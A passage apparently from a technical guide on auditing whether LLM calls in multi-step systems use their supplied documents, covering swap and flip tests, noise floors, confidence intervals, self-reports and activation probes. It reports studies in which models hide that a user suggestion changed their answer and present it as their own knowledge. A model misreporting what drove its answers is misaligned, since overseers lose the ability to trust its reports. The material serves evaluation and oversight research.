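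Swaps take less work than flips because nobody has to edit anything. The developer picks replacement sections of similar length, ideally several for each case, since some might mislead the leaf more than others. Some should have a different correct answer from the original. For example, replacing a placebo section with an open-label one works as a flip and leaves no old sentences to contradict the change. The request has to fit the new section. If the question is about azithromycin and the section describes a knee operation, a leaf that uses its input should report the mismatch, so the prompt needs to allow that response.

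### Replacing messages between agents

Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, used swaps to study agents that pass each other internal states instead of text. Nobody can read these latent messages, so a trace reveals even less than usual. In their setup, one or more agents work on a problem and send a message to a last agent, the receiver, which gives the answer. Zhang and Emu replaced the message just before it reached the receiver and kept everything else the same. They used four settings:

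| Setting | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|
| No message | Only its own prompt |
| Other-example message | The sender's message about a different problem from the same test, of similar length |
| Self-generated message | A message about this problem that the receiver made itself, with the same amount of computation |
| Current-example message | The sender's message about this problem |

Two of their measures compare the receiver's predictions. Write *P* for the probabilities it assigns to the next token and *D* for the distance between two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical. Then, averaged over all problems:

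- sensitivity to presence = *D*(*P*(current), *P*(none))
- sensitivity to identity = *D*(*P*(current), *P*(other))

A receiver that responds only to having a message scores high on the first and near zero on the second. Neither measure shows whether the message helps, so Zhang and Emu also compared accuracy. With *U* for accuracy in each setting:

*U*(current) − *U*(none) = [*U*(other) − *U*(none)] + [*U*(current) − *U*(other)]

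The total effect of the message always equals the other-example effect plus the content effect, because *U*(other) cancels out. The two effects measured in the experiment are shown here in percentage points for two sizes of the open model Qwen3. GSM8K contains school math word problems, MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and ARC-Challenge contains science questions.

| Model and test | Problems | Total effect | Other-example effect | Content effect |
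|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

In the first row, the receiver scored only 1.00 point lower with a message than without one, but this small difference combines two larger, opposing effects. A message about the wrong problem lowered the score by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the right message raised the score by 5.17. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. Comparing only the runs with and without a message would make the message seem to do almost nothing.

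The third row carries the opposite risk, because the total gain overstates the evidence that the receiver used the message. A gain of 15 points on 60 problems is nine more correct answers, but messages about other problems produced five of those nine on average (8.33 points). Only the remaining four (6.67 points) depended on the message's content.

Useful content does not have to come from another agent. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's message than with one it had generated itself, although the interval includes zero. A developer can run the same control on a decomposed system by letting a leaf write its own notes and comparing its performance with those notes to its performance with notes from an earlier step.

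Sensitivity was a poor guide to usefulness. Some messages shifted the receiver's first token a lot without improving its accuracy, and on MATH-500 accuracy rose even in runs where the first token barely shifted. The models reasoned at length before answering, so their first token may have been only weakly related to the answer.

The method is more useful to other developers than these figures, which come from two small models of one family and at most 100 problems per test. The 95% interval for the 6.67-point content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50, and both parts of the GSM8K result change sign between the two model sizes.

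### The same sum for the placebo leaf

The invented placebo leaf shows how to read the identity's two parts. The table compares three leaves on a collection in which 80% of trials used a placebo. The swapped section comes from another trial chosen at random, and an answer counts as correct if it is right for the original trial. The first two leaves answer yes when they receive no section.

| Leaf | No section | Another trial's section | Its own section | Total = other + content |
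|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads | 80% | 66.2% | 95% | +15.0 = −13.8 + 28.8 |
| Reads on 60% of calls | 80% | 71.7% | 89% | +9.0 = −8.3 + 17.3 |
| Reports an empty slot, otherwise answers yes | 0% | 80% | 80% | +80.0 = +80.0 + 0.0 |

The third leaf never uses the content but has by far the largest total effect, so an ablation alone would make it look like the best of the three. The faulty leaf in the second row has a content effect exactly 60% of the sound leaf's, which matches its reading share.

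The sound leaf does worse with the wrong section than with none. It answers yes to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of swapped sections, so it agrees with the original trial only 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.23 = 66.2% of the time. A negative other-example effect can therefore be a sign that the leaf's answers depend closely on the section it is given.

This complicates the audit of latent messages. The other-example effect combines the effect of having any message with the effect of following a misleading one, so the −6.17 points on GSM8K could have come from either. To separate them, a developer can add a condition with text that has no usable content.

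### Agents that benefit from summaries they do not use

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such conditions on self-improving agents. These agents save experience from earlier tasks and add it to later prompts, while the model stays the same. The experience can be a raw record of the steps in a past success or a summary of the lessons learned. The study covered four agent designs, 13 models and 9 environments, including web shopping, household tasks in a text simulation and question answering.

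Zhao and colleagues altered the summaries in four ways:

| Version | What the agent received |
|---|---|
| Emptied | The usual introductory line, with nothing after it |
| Corrupted | The same advice with some words deleted or replaced by error codes |
| Irrelevant | General remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Filler | Rows of symbols |

They also emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. On 134 household tasks, an agent team using Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time. Its success rate fell to 47.8% when irrelevant records replaced the curated ones, but only to 77.6%, a difference of one task, when filler replaced the summaries. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the records the team had collected itself lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. The pattern held for larger and smaller models.

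One of the designs stores only summaries, so the agents had no raw records to fall back on. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the summaries lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks, but corrupted, irrelevant and filler versions did little damage, and some slightly raised it. Apparently the agent benefited from having a block of advice in its prompt, regardless of its content. This is a concern for decomposed systems, which often pass summaries from one step to the next.

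The corrupted version is weak evidence for this conclusion. In the published example, a reader can still follow most of the advice, so an agent that performs just as well with it may have understood it. Filler and irrelevant text are better tests. The original advice was also often vague. For example, it suggested a more specific search when the first one fails, which a capable model might try anyway.

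The agents did sometimes use the summaries, however. One agent calculating a refund followed a stored tip not to open the order details and failed a task that it had completed without the tip. If summaries help on some tasks and hurt on others, the overall success rate can stay level while many individual results change.

The difference between records and summaries was smaller on knowledge questions. On two sets of multi-step questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62% and 48% with its normal experience. With altered records or summaries, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 43% to 47% on the second. The model probably knew many of the answers already. With only 100 questions per set, a five-point drop could also be chance.

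### The wrong message changes answers too

A document can change a leaf's answers even if the leaf didn't use it, as a control experiment in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the main setup, a helper model wrote background knowledge for a multiple-choice question, and a second model read it before answering. In the control, the second model instead read a message that the helper had written for a different question.

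The wrong message changed between 4.0% and 29.8% of answers compared with no message, depending on the models and the test. Run-to-run randomness cannot explain this, because repeating the unchanged call reproduced every output. For one pair of models on 742 science questions, the right message changed 23.5% of answers and the wrong one 20.5%, so the share of changed answers alone does little to distinguish the two messages.

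Accuracy is a clearer measure. With the right message, correct answers in this group rose from 490 to 523. The right message produced more correct answers than the wrong one in six of the seven combinations of model and test, by between 1 and 30 questions.

The same control also shows that any disturbance turns some of a leaf's wrong answers into right ones by luck. It is therefore an easy mistake to assume that the document helped in every case the leaf got wrong without it and right with it.

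Li and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They imagined a perfect selector that picks the correct answer whenever any version of the prompt produced it. They compared the real messages with two inputs that carry no relevant content, the wrong message and a reordered list of options. When they matched these inputs to change as many answers as the real messages, the selector gained a median of 76% as much from them. A count of rescued cases therefore proves little unless the developer subtracts the cases that went wrong. The 76% isn't the share of the real benefit that was luck, though, because the two kinds of input changed different answers.

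### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often the answer changes when the same call runs again unchanged. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured it for three models on 150 tasks that required calling a tool correctly. Each model ran each task ten times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next token. The three models switched between right and wrong answers on only one, three and four tasks, respectively.

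Even with this setting, a cloud service may return different outputs for the same input. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) explains that parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding, and that the service may send requests to different machines. One changed token near the start of a long output can then alter everything after it.

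Chen and colleagues removed extra spaces from the prompt, put neutral labels around the request or added a general instruction to use the tools. Each model's accuracy stayed almost the same after these harmless changes, but different tasks succeeded. By the study's measure of how much results varied task by task, the changes had 11 to 58 times the effect of a rerun. A developer who compares flips only with reruns may therefore mistake sensitivity to wording for use of the evidence, so null edits like these give a more relevant baseline.

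An average floor can also hide a few very unstable cases, so it helps to record the floor separately for each document. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes five repeated runs in which most queries gave identical results, while a few alternated between complete success and complete failure.

Comparing one run before an edit with one run after it is unreliable for the same reason. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) recommends collecting several outputs from each version and applying a permutation test. This test pools the outputs, shuffles them into two groups many times and counts how often those groups differ as much as the original two did.

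Suppose the faulty placebo leaf answers yes in 10 of 10 runs on the original section and 4 of 10 on the flipped one. Randomly shuffling the answers between the two versions produces a gap that large about 1% of the time, so the edit almost certainly had an effect. If the counts were 9 and 4, the figure would be nearly 6%, which most researchers would not consider clear evidence. Ten runs per version are enough to detect a large effect on one document but can easily miss a moderate one.

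For longer answers, Rauba and colleagues use a similarity score to compare the meaning of the outputs instead of counting exact matches. The test can then detect only differences that affect the score.

### What 34 out of 60 establishes

Suppose a developer runs a leaf once on each of 60 verified flips, and it follows 34 of them. The observed rate is 34/60 = 56.7%. For a share *p* observed in *n* independent tests, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

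[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Here the interval is (0.567 + 0.032 ± 0.129) / 1.064, or about 44% to 68%. A sound leaf's rate of 95% is far above this range, so this leaf clearly has a problem. The test does not establish whether it follows more or less than half of all flips. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 380 flips.

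The interval also assumes that the tests are independent. Sixty flips made from six papers, ten from each, provide much less information than 60 flips from 60 papers, because the leaf may treat all versions of one paper alike.

Pairing makes better use of the same number of runs. The developer compares the original and edited versions of each document, rather than comparing average accuracy on one set of original documents with accuracy on a different set of edited ones. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some documents being harder than others.

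*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging can help when comparing two models on 164 programming problems. If the models get about half the problems right, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

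### Showing that an edit has no effect

Sometimes the developer wants to show that nothing changes, for example after a null edit or when a document seems irrelevant to a leaf. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test can miss even a large one. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains, the developer needs to set a margin in advance and collect enough data to show that the difference is smaller than that margin.

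Suppose a leaf gives the same answer before and after a null edit in 59 independent tests. If the true change rate were 5% or more, the chance of seeing no changes would be at most 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.85%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. With 58 tests the chance would be 5.1%, so 59 is the minimum. If one answer changes, the developer needs 93 tests in total to reach the same conclusion.

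For an average effect, such as a difference in accuracy, the usual method is an equivalence test. The developer calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

The margin should reflect what would matter in practice. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. If a developer instead calculates the smallest margin that the data support, that margin may be too wide to be useful. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a replication with 33 cases could rule out only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, so it counts as inconclusive.

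Very large tests have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect too small to matter will differ detectably from zero. A margin keeps the developer from treating that difference as important.

The findings on swapped messages and summaries look less certain by this standard. Zhang and Emu set a margin of one percentage point, and none of the intervals they plotted for the value of the content or of a second agent fell within it. Zhao and colleagues found a difference of one task in 134 when filler replaced the summaries. If ten tasks changed from success to failure and nine from failure to success, the 90% interval would run from −6.1 to +4.6 points, so the summaries' content could still add several points.

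An equivalence test on accuracy also cannot show that a leaf ignores its document. In this example, 19 outcomes changed even though accuracy barely moved. To claim that a leaf ignores its document, the developer has to put an upper bound on the rate of changed answers.

### An average does not certify one call

A leaf that follows 34 of 60 flips might follow each flip with a probability of 57%, or it might always follow the same 34 flips and never the other 26. One run per flip cannot distinguish these two kinds of leaf. A second run can, because the first kind would repeat its behavior on only about 0.57² + 0.43² = 51% of flips, and the second kind would repeat it on all of them.

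The two leaves need different repairs. Majority voting over repeated calls can help the first leaf but not the second, which needs a different prompt or model for the documents it fails on.

Even an exact average can leave it uncertain whether the leaf read its input on a particular call. On a trial with a placebo, the invented leaf answers "yes" on 97% of calls, 57% after reading the section and 40% without reading it. A particular "yes" therefore has a 59% chance (57/97) of resting on the text. Every "no" rests on the text, because this leaf never answers "no" without reading. Rerunning the call on edited versions of the document would show how the leaf tends to treat that document, but not whether it read the section on the recorded call.

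Averages can also hide whole groups of bad cases. Li and colleagues used a stricter form of the no-changes calculation to decide when the second model could skip the helper's message. Their test pools all the questions where the message is skipped and allows up to 5% of the answers to change. When the helper sent internal states instead of text, skipping the message changed 37 of 1,069 answers (3.5%) on a broad test of academic knowledge, but 12 of 72 (17%) among the engineering questions. Certifying each subject separately solved this, but the share of questions where the model could skip the message fell from 40.5% to 11.1%, because each subject had less data.

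The result also depends on the program that extracts the answer. In another test by Li and colleagues, 11 of 1,047 skipped answers changed, or about 1%. The rate rose to 5.2% when they used a different program to extract the chosen option from the same outputs. The second program rejected some answers because they contained strings such as "tan", which it treated as mathematics. A certificate for a leaf applies to that leaf with its current prompt, model and answer parser.

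### Dividing a budget among many leaves

A system may make a million calls from only a few dozen prompts, so the unit to test is the combination of prompt and model. Swaps make a cheap first test. The number of further runs depends on what the developer wants to establish:

| Goal | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Tell a leaf that follows 95% of flips from one that follows 57% | 20 flips |
| Show that null edits change under 5% of answers | 59, if none change |
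| Show the same for each of 40 leaves, with 95% confidence in all the claims together | 131 per leaf, if none change |
| Show that null edits change under 1% of answers | 299, if none change |
| Show that accuracy differs by less than one point, when an edit changes whether 20% of answers are correct | About 5,400 pairs |

In the first row, a leaf fails if it follows 16 or fewer of the 20 flips. A sound leaf then fails 1.6% of the time, and the faulty one passes 0.8% of the time. With only ten flips and a passing score of eight, the faulty leaf would pass 12% of the time. Twenty flips are too few to find a mild fault reliably, because a leaf that skips 10% of its sections would pass about two-thirds of the time.

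Small error rates add up when there are many leaves. If all 40 leaves are sound, the chance that at least one fails the 20-flip test is about 47%. Retesting the failures on 20 new flips solves this with few extra runs, since a sound leaf would fail twice only about once in 4,000 tries. For claims about all the leaves together, the simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of claims. With 40 leaves, each test has to meet a level of 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which raises the required number of runs from 59 to 131.

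A developer also has to choose between testing more documents and repeating runs on the same ones. Wang separates the variation between documents, *V*(documents), from the variation between runs on one document, *V*(runs). With *n* documents and *k* runs on each, the variance of the average is

[*V*(documents) + *V*(runs)/*k*] / *n*.

When preparing a document takes no work, as is usually the case for swaps, one run on each of many documents is best, because new documents reduce both kinds of variation. A verified flip takes human work, so repeated runs on the same document become worthwhile. If preparing a document costs *h* times as much as a run, the most efficient number of runs per document is about √(*h* × *V*(runs)/*V*(documents)). For example, if a flip costs as much as 100 runs and both sources contribute equal variation, ten runs per document is most efficient.

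Wang found that when comparing models, results often vary more between runs than between test items, which favors repeating runs. Chen and colleagues saw so little variation between runs at temperature 0 that they considered extra reruns not worthwhile. Running a dozen documents five times each gives the developer a rough idea of which finding applies before spending the rest of the budget.

The remaining runs should go first to leaves whose errors would do the most damage and are hardest to notice. A leaf that decides whether a trial enters a medical review should get more tests than one that formats a date, even if the date formatter is called a thousand times as often.

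## What the model reports and what its internals show

A system that makes a million calls can rerun only a few of them. It would help if the original run carried some sign of whether the leaf used its material, either in what the model writes about its answer or in the numbers inside the network while it writes. Such a sign is useful only to the extent that its developers chose a suitable definition of using the material and that it still works for a new task. It also has to be accurate enough to replace a rerun or to pick out the calls that most need one.

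### Asking the leaf what it relied on

The easiest signal to collect is a line at the end of the answer that names the information the answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such lines are. They gave models general-knowledge questions along with a piece of information that pointed to a known answer, such as a user's suggestion. Each response had to end with "RELIED ON:" followed by either the information or "none".

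To check the line, they sampled one answer with the information in the prompt and four without it. Their rule sorts each case as follows:

| Answer with the information | Answers without it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The one it points to | At most one of the four is the same | Influential |
| The one it points to | Two are the same | Not scored |
| The one it points to | At least three are the same | Not influential |
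| A different one | Any | Not influential |

The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential pieces of information that the model credits and the share of non-influential pieces that it does not credit. A model that credits every piece or none scores 0.50.

On 1,708 questions with user suggestions, eleven commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Most rarely credited a suggestion that had changed their answer, like the judges that never mentioned the date labels that shifted their verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% of influential suggestions and GPT-6.1-sol credited 17%. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

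Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller open models on their own responses, changing only the last line to match the label. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after training.

| Model | All answers | Only answers that agree with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.49 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.68 → 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.64 → 0.74 |

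The right-hand column is more meaningful. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores 0.76 to 0.89 on all answers without consulting the model, because models rarely reach a wrong suggested answer on their own. On answers that agree with the suggestion, the same rule scores exactly 0.50, so the trained models' lines add information there.

Trained models still sometimes fail to report that they relied on a suggestion. Without a suggestion, the trained 8B model correctly answered four times out of four that Patrick Duffy played Bobby Ewing in the television series *Dallas*. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, the model answered J.R. Ewing and wrote "RELIED ON: none". Annotators examined 50 such omissions and found that in 32 of them the model presented the suggested answer as its own knowledge.

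Simpler fixes did not work nearly as well. Spelling out the rule in the prompt raised the untrained 8B model only from 0.49 to 0.56. When the model was trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74, but the final line stayed at 0.50. A developer who keeps only the final answer in the trace would lose those acknowledgments.

Part of the signal also doesn't depend on self-knowledge. Among answers that adopted the suggestion, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion ranked an influential case above a non-influential one 78% of the time. Adding the model's line raised this to 87%. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim that the lines are accurate, but not that the model observes its own workings.

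### An accurate "none" from a leaf that read everything

Their definition of influence measures "dependence, not internal reliance", so information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as non-influential, however much the model used it.

This is a serious limitation for the invented placebo leaf, which always answers "yes" when it is given no methods section. Even if the leaf reads every word of a section describing a placebo, the correct report for its "yes" would be "none".

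Only a "no" on an open-label trial can be labeled influential. That happens on 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% of the sound leaf's calls and 0.2 × 0.57 = 11.4% of the faulty leaf's. A perfectly accurate reporter would therefore write "none" on 81% of the sound leaf's calls, even though that leaf reads every section. Since this leaf never answers "no" without reading, a developer who knew its prior could fill in the line without asking the leaf.

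Training labels based on flips would suit this leaf better, because a sound leaf would usually change its answer after a flip even where its prior was right. Someone would have to prepare the edited documents for training, but only once.

### Self-reports on new material

Training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI, and its effect carried over partly to other kinds of information. For the 8B model, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when the answer appeared in the question's metadata, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be an expert. With different wording, the gain on metadata shrank to 0.04.

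The training failed for notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When a note simply stated a wrong answer, the trained model was right only 1% of the time, so it was clearly following the note. Yet it credited the note in only 2% of the cases where the note influenced its answer. Training on user suggestions alone lowered accuracy on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53.

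Longer passages that argue for a wrong answer are closer to the documents a leaf receives. On these passages, the untrained 8B model credited 98% of the influential ones but also 65% of the non-influential ones. After training, it credited 86% to 92% of the influential passages and 21% to 38% of the non-influential ones across three runs.

Prompts with two conflicting sources were harder, with scores of 0.75 to 0.79. When the influential source was another AI's answer, the two trained Qwen models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases. This matters for decomposed systems because their leaves constantly receive the output of other calls.

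Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in two 8-billion-parameter models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted phrases into prompts and trained the models to predict whether a phrase had changed their decision. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66, yet the models still struggled to mention the phrases when explaining their decisions. Rewarding the right mentions produced a correlation of up to 0.664 between a phrase's influence and whether the model mentioned it, and up to 0.691 on questions from new data sets. The training transferred between neutral phrases and user opinions in only one of the two models, and only weakly.

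Labels can also go out of date, because training changes a model's answers along with its explanations. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how their answers would change if a cue, such as a hint, were absent. The labels were based on each model's behavior before this training. When training also kept ordinary answers close to the original ones, the explanations matched the model's new behavior better than its old behavior. Where the two differed, the explanations matched the new behavior 79%, 82% and 63% of the time in three tasks. Without that constraint, they matched the old behavior better.

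Guo and colleagues also copied activations, the numbers the network computes internally, from one run into another. When a copy shifted the answer, it tended to shift the explanation the same way, with a correlation of 0.89. This is decent evidence that the explanation draws on the computation behind the answer, so a developer may not need new labels after every small update to a leaf.

Even so, a rerun is more accurate than a self-report. Zhou and colleagues found that one extra answer without the information reproduced the four-sample labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, compared with 0.79 to 0.90 for trained self-reports. The rerun's score is slightly inflated because the extra answer was one of the four samples. Self-reports make more sense when a prompt contains many sources or when removing one would break the task. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend using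 them alongside reruns, not in place of them. A leaf with one document is easy to rerun, so its self-report is most useful for choosing which calls to check.

### Words that matter for no good reason

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared self-reports with the effects of removals at a much finer scale. They removed one earlier word at a time from reasoning a model had written and checked whether the model's most likely next word changed. When it did, they marked the removed word in the original text and asked the same model whether deleting it would change the next word. Across four open models and three question sets, the models wrongly answered no in 10.7% to 79.7% of these cases.

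This is less damning than it sounds, because many of the words are trivial. In one example, the word "and" appeared 17 words before the point being predicted. With it, the model's top choice was "complete", at 14.4%. Without it, "complete" fell to 8.5% and swapped places with a close candidate, "significant", at 12.1%. People reviewed 150 of the words that one model had labeled irrelevant and agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning.

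A second test removed words from the prompt and measured how much the probability of the whole response shifted. The models dismissed 9.1% to 68.0% of the words whose removal had a substantial effect. However, Jiang and colleagues told the models in the question that common words like "the" and "and" are almost always filler, and did not try a more neutral wording. A shift in probability also does not necessarily change the answer.

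The mismatch is real, but it mostly concerns sensitivity to wording, which null edits also measure. It provides little evidence about whether a leaf can detect that a whole document changed its answer. It may still be a reason to ask about documents or passages instead of single words.

The second test also contains a useful shortcut. Instead of generating a new response, Jiang and colleagues calculated how probable the recorded response would have been without each word. Write *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ for the tokens of the response. For any prompt *C*, the average log-probability is

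*L*(*C*) = (1/*m*) Σ log *P*(*sⱼ* | *C*, *s*₁, …, *sⱼ*₋₁),

and the influence of a word is the absolute difference between *L* with the word in the prompt and *L* without it. Checking every word in the prompt took about half as long as generating the response with one model and 0.7 times as long with another.

A developer could apply this to a leaf by removing the whole methods section and rescoring the recorded answer once. The model must be able to return probabilities for supplied text, which not every commercial service allows. The method also works poorly when the response quotes the section before answering, because the quotation still supports the answer after the section is removed.

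### Probes for answers that ignore an image

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a run from the model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is a list of activations, training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and σ converts the result into a probability. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain information about the property. They do not show that the model uses that information.

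*Mirage Probes* applies this to mirages, the confident descriptions that models give of images they never received. It aims to detect the same behavior when an image is present. Nobody can observe that directly, so the labels come from pairs of runs with and without the image. A response counts as mirage-like if both runs give the same answer in similar words. It counts as non-mirage if, without the image, the model reported that it could not see one or expressed uncertainty. The probes are not trained on the remaining pairs.

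As with the placebo leaf, a careful reading that confirms the model's first guess would therefore get the wrong label.

The researchers reworded each question four times to keep the probes from just learning which topics produce mirages. They kept the questions for which some versions produced a mirage-like response and others did not, and took one version of each kind. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs, for two open models and three tests, where guessing would score 50%.

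| Source of the prediction | Runs per call | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Activations with the image (linear probe) | 1 | 57% to 81% |
| Difference between activations with and without the image (linear probe) | 2 | 58% to 97% |
| Words in the response | 1 | 45% to 67% |

The impressive figures in the second row require a run without the image. Using that run saves no work, because anyone who has both runs can simply compare the responses, which is how the labels were produced.

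The first row is more relevant, and its upper end is probably too high. For one group of activations, the published figure is the best test result from all the places the researchers tried a probe. Some training sets were also tiny, and the smallest had 18 examples.

When the training data was not made up of matched pairs, the words of the response predicted the label better (68% to 82%) than a linear probe on the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers (57% to 73%). *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports the same problem in a different setting, where ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat probes of the model's internals. It also warns that labels assigned by rule of thumb can create an apparent signal that survives transfer tests. Anyone building a probe for a leaf should therefore first try a classifier that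 reads only the output.

There is little evidence about how well the mirage signal transfers to other tests or other kinds of question. *Mirage Probes* reports results across different tests only for the word-based classifier, and most of those were near chance. In a narrower comparison within two tests, a probe trained on questions that seemed answerable from text alone scored 61% on questions that seemed to need the image. It scored only 60% on the kind of question it was trained on, so it had little accuracy to lose.

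The signal may be weak because mirages come in two kinds, one in which the model builds a false internal picture and another in which it answers from the wording alone. A single probe might not recognize both. This is the researchers' hypothesis, and they have not tested it by intervening on the activations.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) does test whether probes that detect unsupported statements transfer to new data. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a bad response as more suspect than a good one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on one collection scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in another, but 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The training data contained no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it did contain summaries. Because these probes read the activations of a separate observer model, they can show whether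 an answer fits its source but not how the original model produced it, so a faulty placebo leaf would pass if its answer happened to be right.

### Heads and layers that carry learned facts

Other research looks for the parts of a model that supply learned knowledge. Attention heads are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In 2024, Jin and colleagues proposed that some heads promote knowledge learned in training and others promote information from the prompt. If so, a detector could compare the activity of the two kinds during a call and report which one dominated the output.

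Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the most influential heads use both the model's memory and the prompt. They gave Gemma-2b, a small open model, false statements about capital cities and switched off one head at a time. Switching off a true memory head should make the prompt's answer more likely. The table shows how switching off each of the four heads with the largest effect changed that answer's probability when the false statement was a single sentence.

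| Head | One false sentence | A coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With a longer, coherent passage, two of the four heads reversed and behaved like context heads. A developer who calibrated the simple detector on one-sentence edits would therefore misread half of its strongest signals on fluent documents, which most leaf calls process.

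The heads also interfere with one another. In another experiment, Li and colleagues tried to restore the remembered answer after a coherent false passage. Intervening on the few best heads raised the answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but intervening on about ten raised it only to 0.14. The method they propose keeps only heads whose effect has the same direction for every type of conflict. It also runs the model twice, so it takes no less compute than a rerun.

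Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, appear to store much of what a model learned. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, measured what share of the units in each of these layers was active while Llama-3-8B produced an answer. In layers 20 to 29, the share was higher for answers that contradicted the supplied document. Such answers became less likely when the researchers suppressed the layers they had linked to them, which suggests that those layers contribute to the contradictions.

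However, the labels are a poor measure of whether a model used its input. Huang and colleagues asked each question repeatedly without a document, took the most frequent answer, and labeled it unfaithful if it contradicted the document and faithful if it did not. A correct answer from memory therefore counts as faithful, so high activity may partly distinguish wrong memories from right ones rather than memory from reading. For the placebo leaf, a "yes" given without reading the input would be labeled faithful whenever the trial had a placebo.

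The practical effect of suppression was also small. Removing it from the full method, which also includes further training, raised the share of answers from memory only slightly, from 6.2% to 7.0%, and barely changed the share that followed the document. None of this gives a developer a threshold above which a particular call must have ignored its document.

### Choosing calls to rerun with an imperfect signal

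A weak probe can still reduce the number of calls a developer has to rerun. Suppose a probe flags 70% of the calls in which the placebo leaf ignores its section and 30% of the calls in which it reads the section. These rates are within the range for single-run mirage probes. In 1,000 calls, the leaf ignores its section 400 times. The probe flags 280 of those calls and 180 of the other 600, so the developer reruns 460. A developer who chose calls at random would have to rerun 700 to catch as many ignored sections.

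The same figures can estimate how often the leaf skips its section. If *t* is the share of unread calls that the probe flags and *f* the share of read calls that it flags by mistake, then

share unread = (share flagged − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (0.46 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 40%.

This estimate depends heavily on how well the probe transfers to new fields. If the probe mistakenly flags 40% of read calls in a new field instead of 30%, a leaf that reads every section will have 40% of its calls flagged. The old formula would then give a skip rate of (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 25%, when the true rate is zero. The developer has to rerun a random sample of calls from the new field, including some that the probe did not flag, to catch this error. Those reruns should use flips instead of removals.

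## Designing calls that can answer only from their input

A developer can make a leaf less likely to ignore its material by removing everything else in the call that leads to the same answer. Titles, labels and earlier verdicts are text in the prompt, so the developer can delete them. The developer can't delete what the model learned in training, but can make it harder to apply to the case at hand.

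### Finding what else gives the answer away

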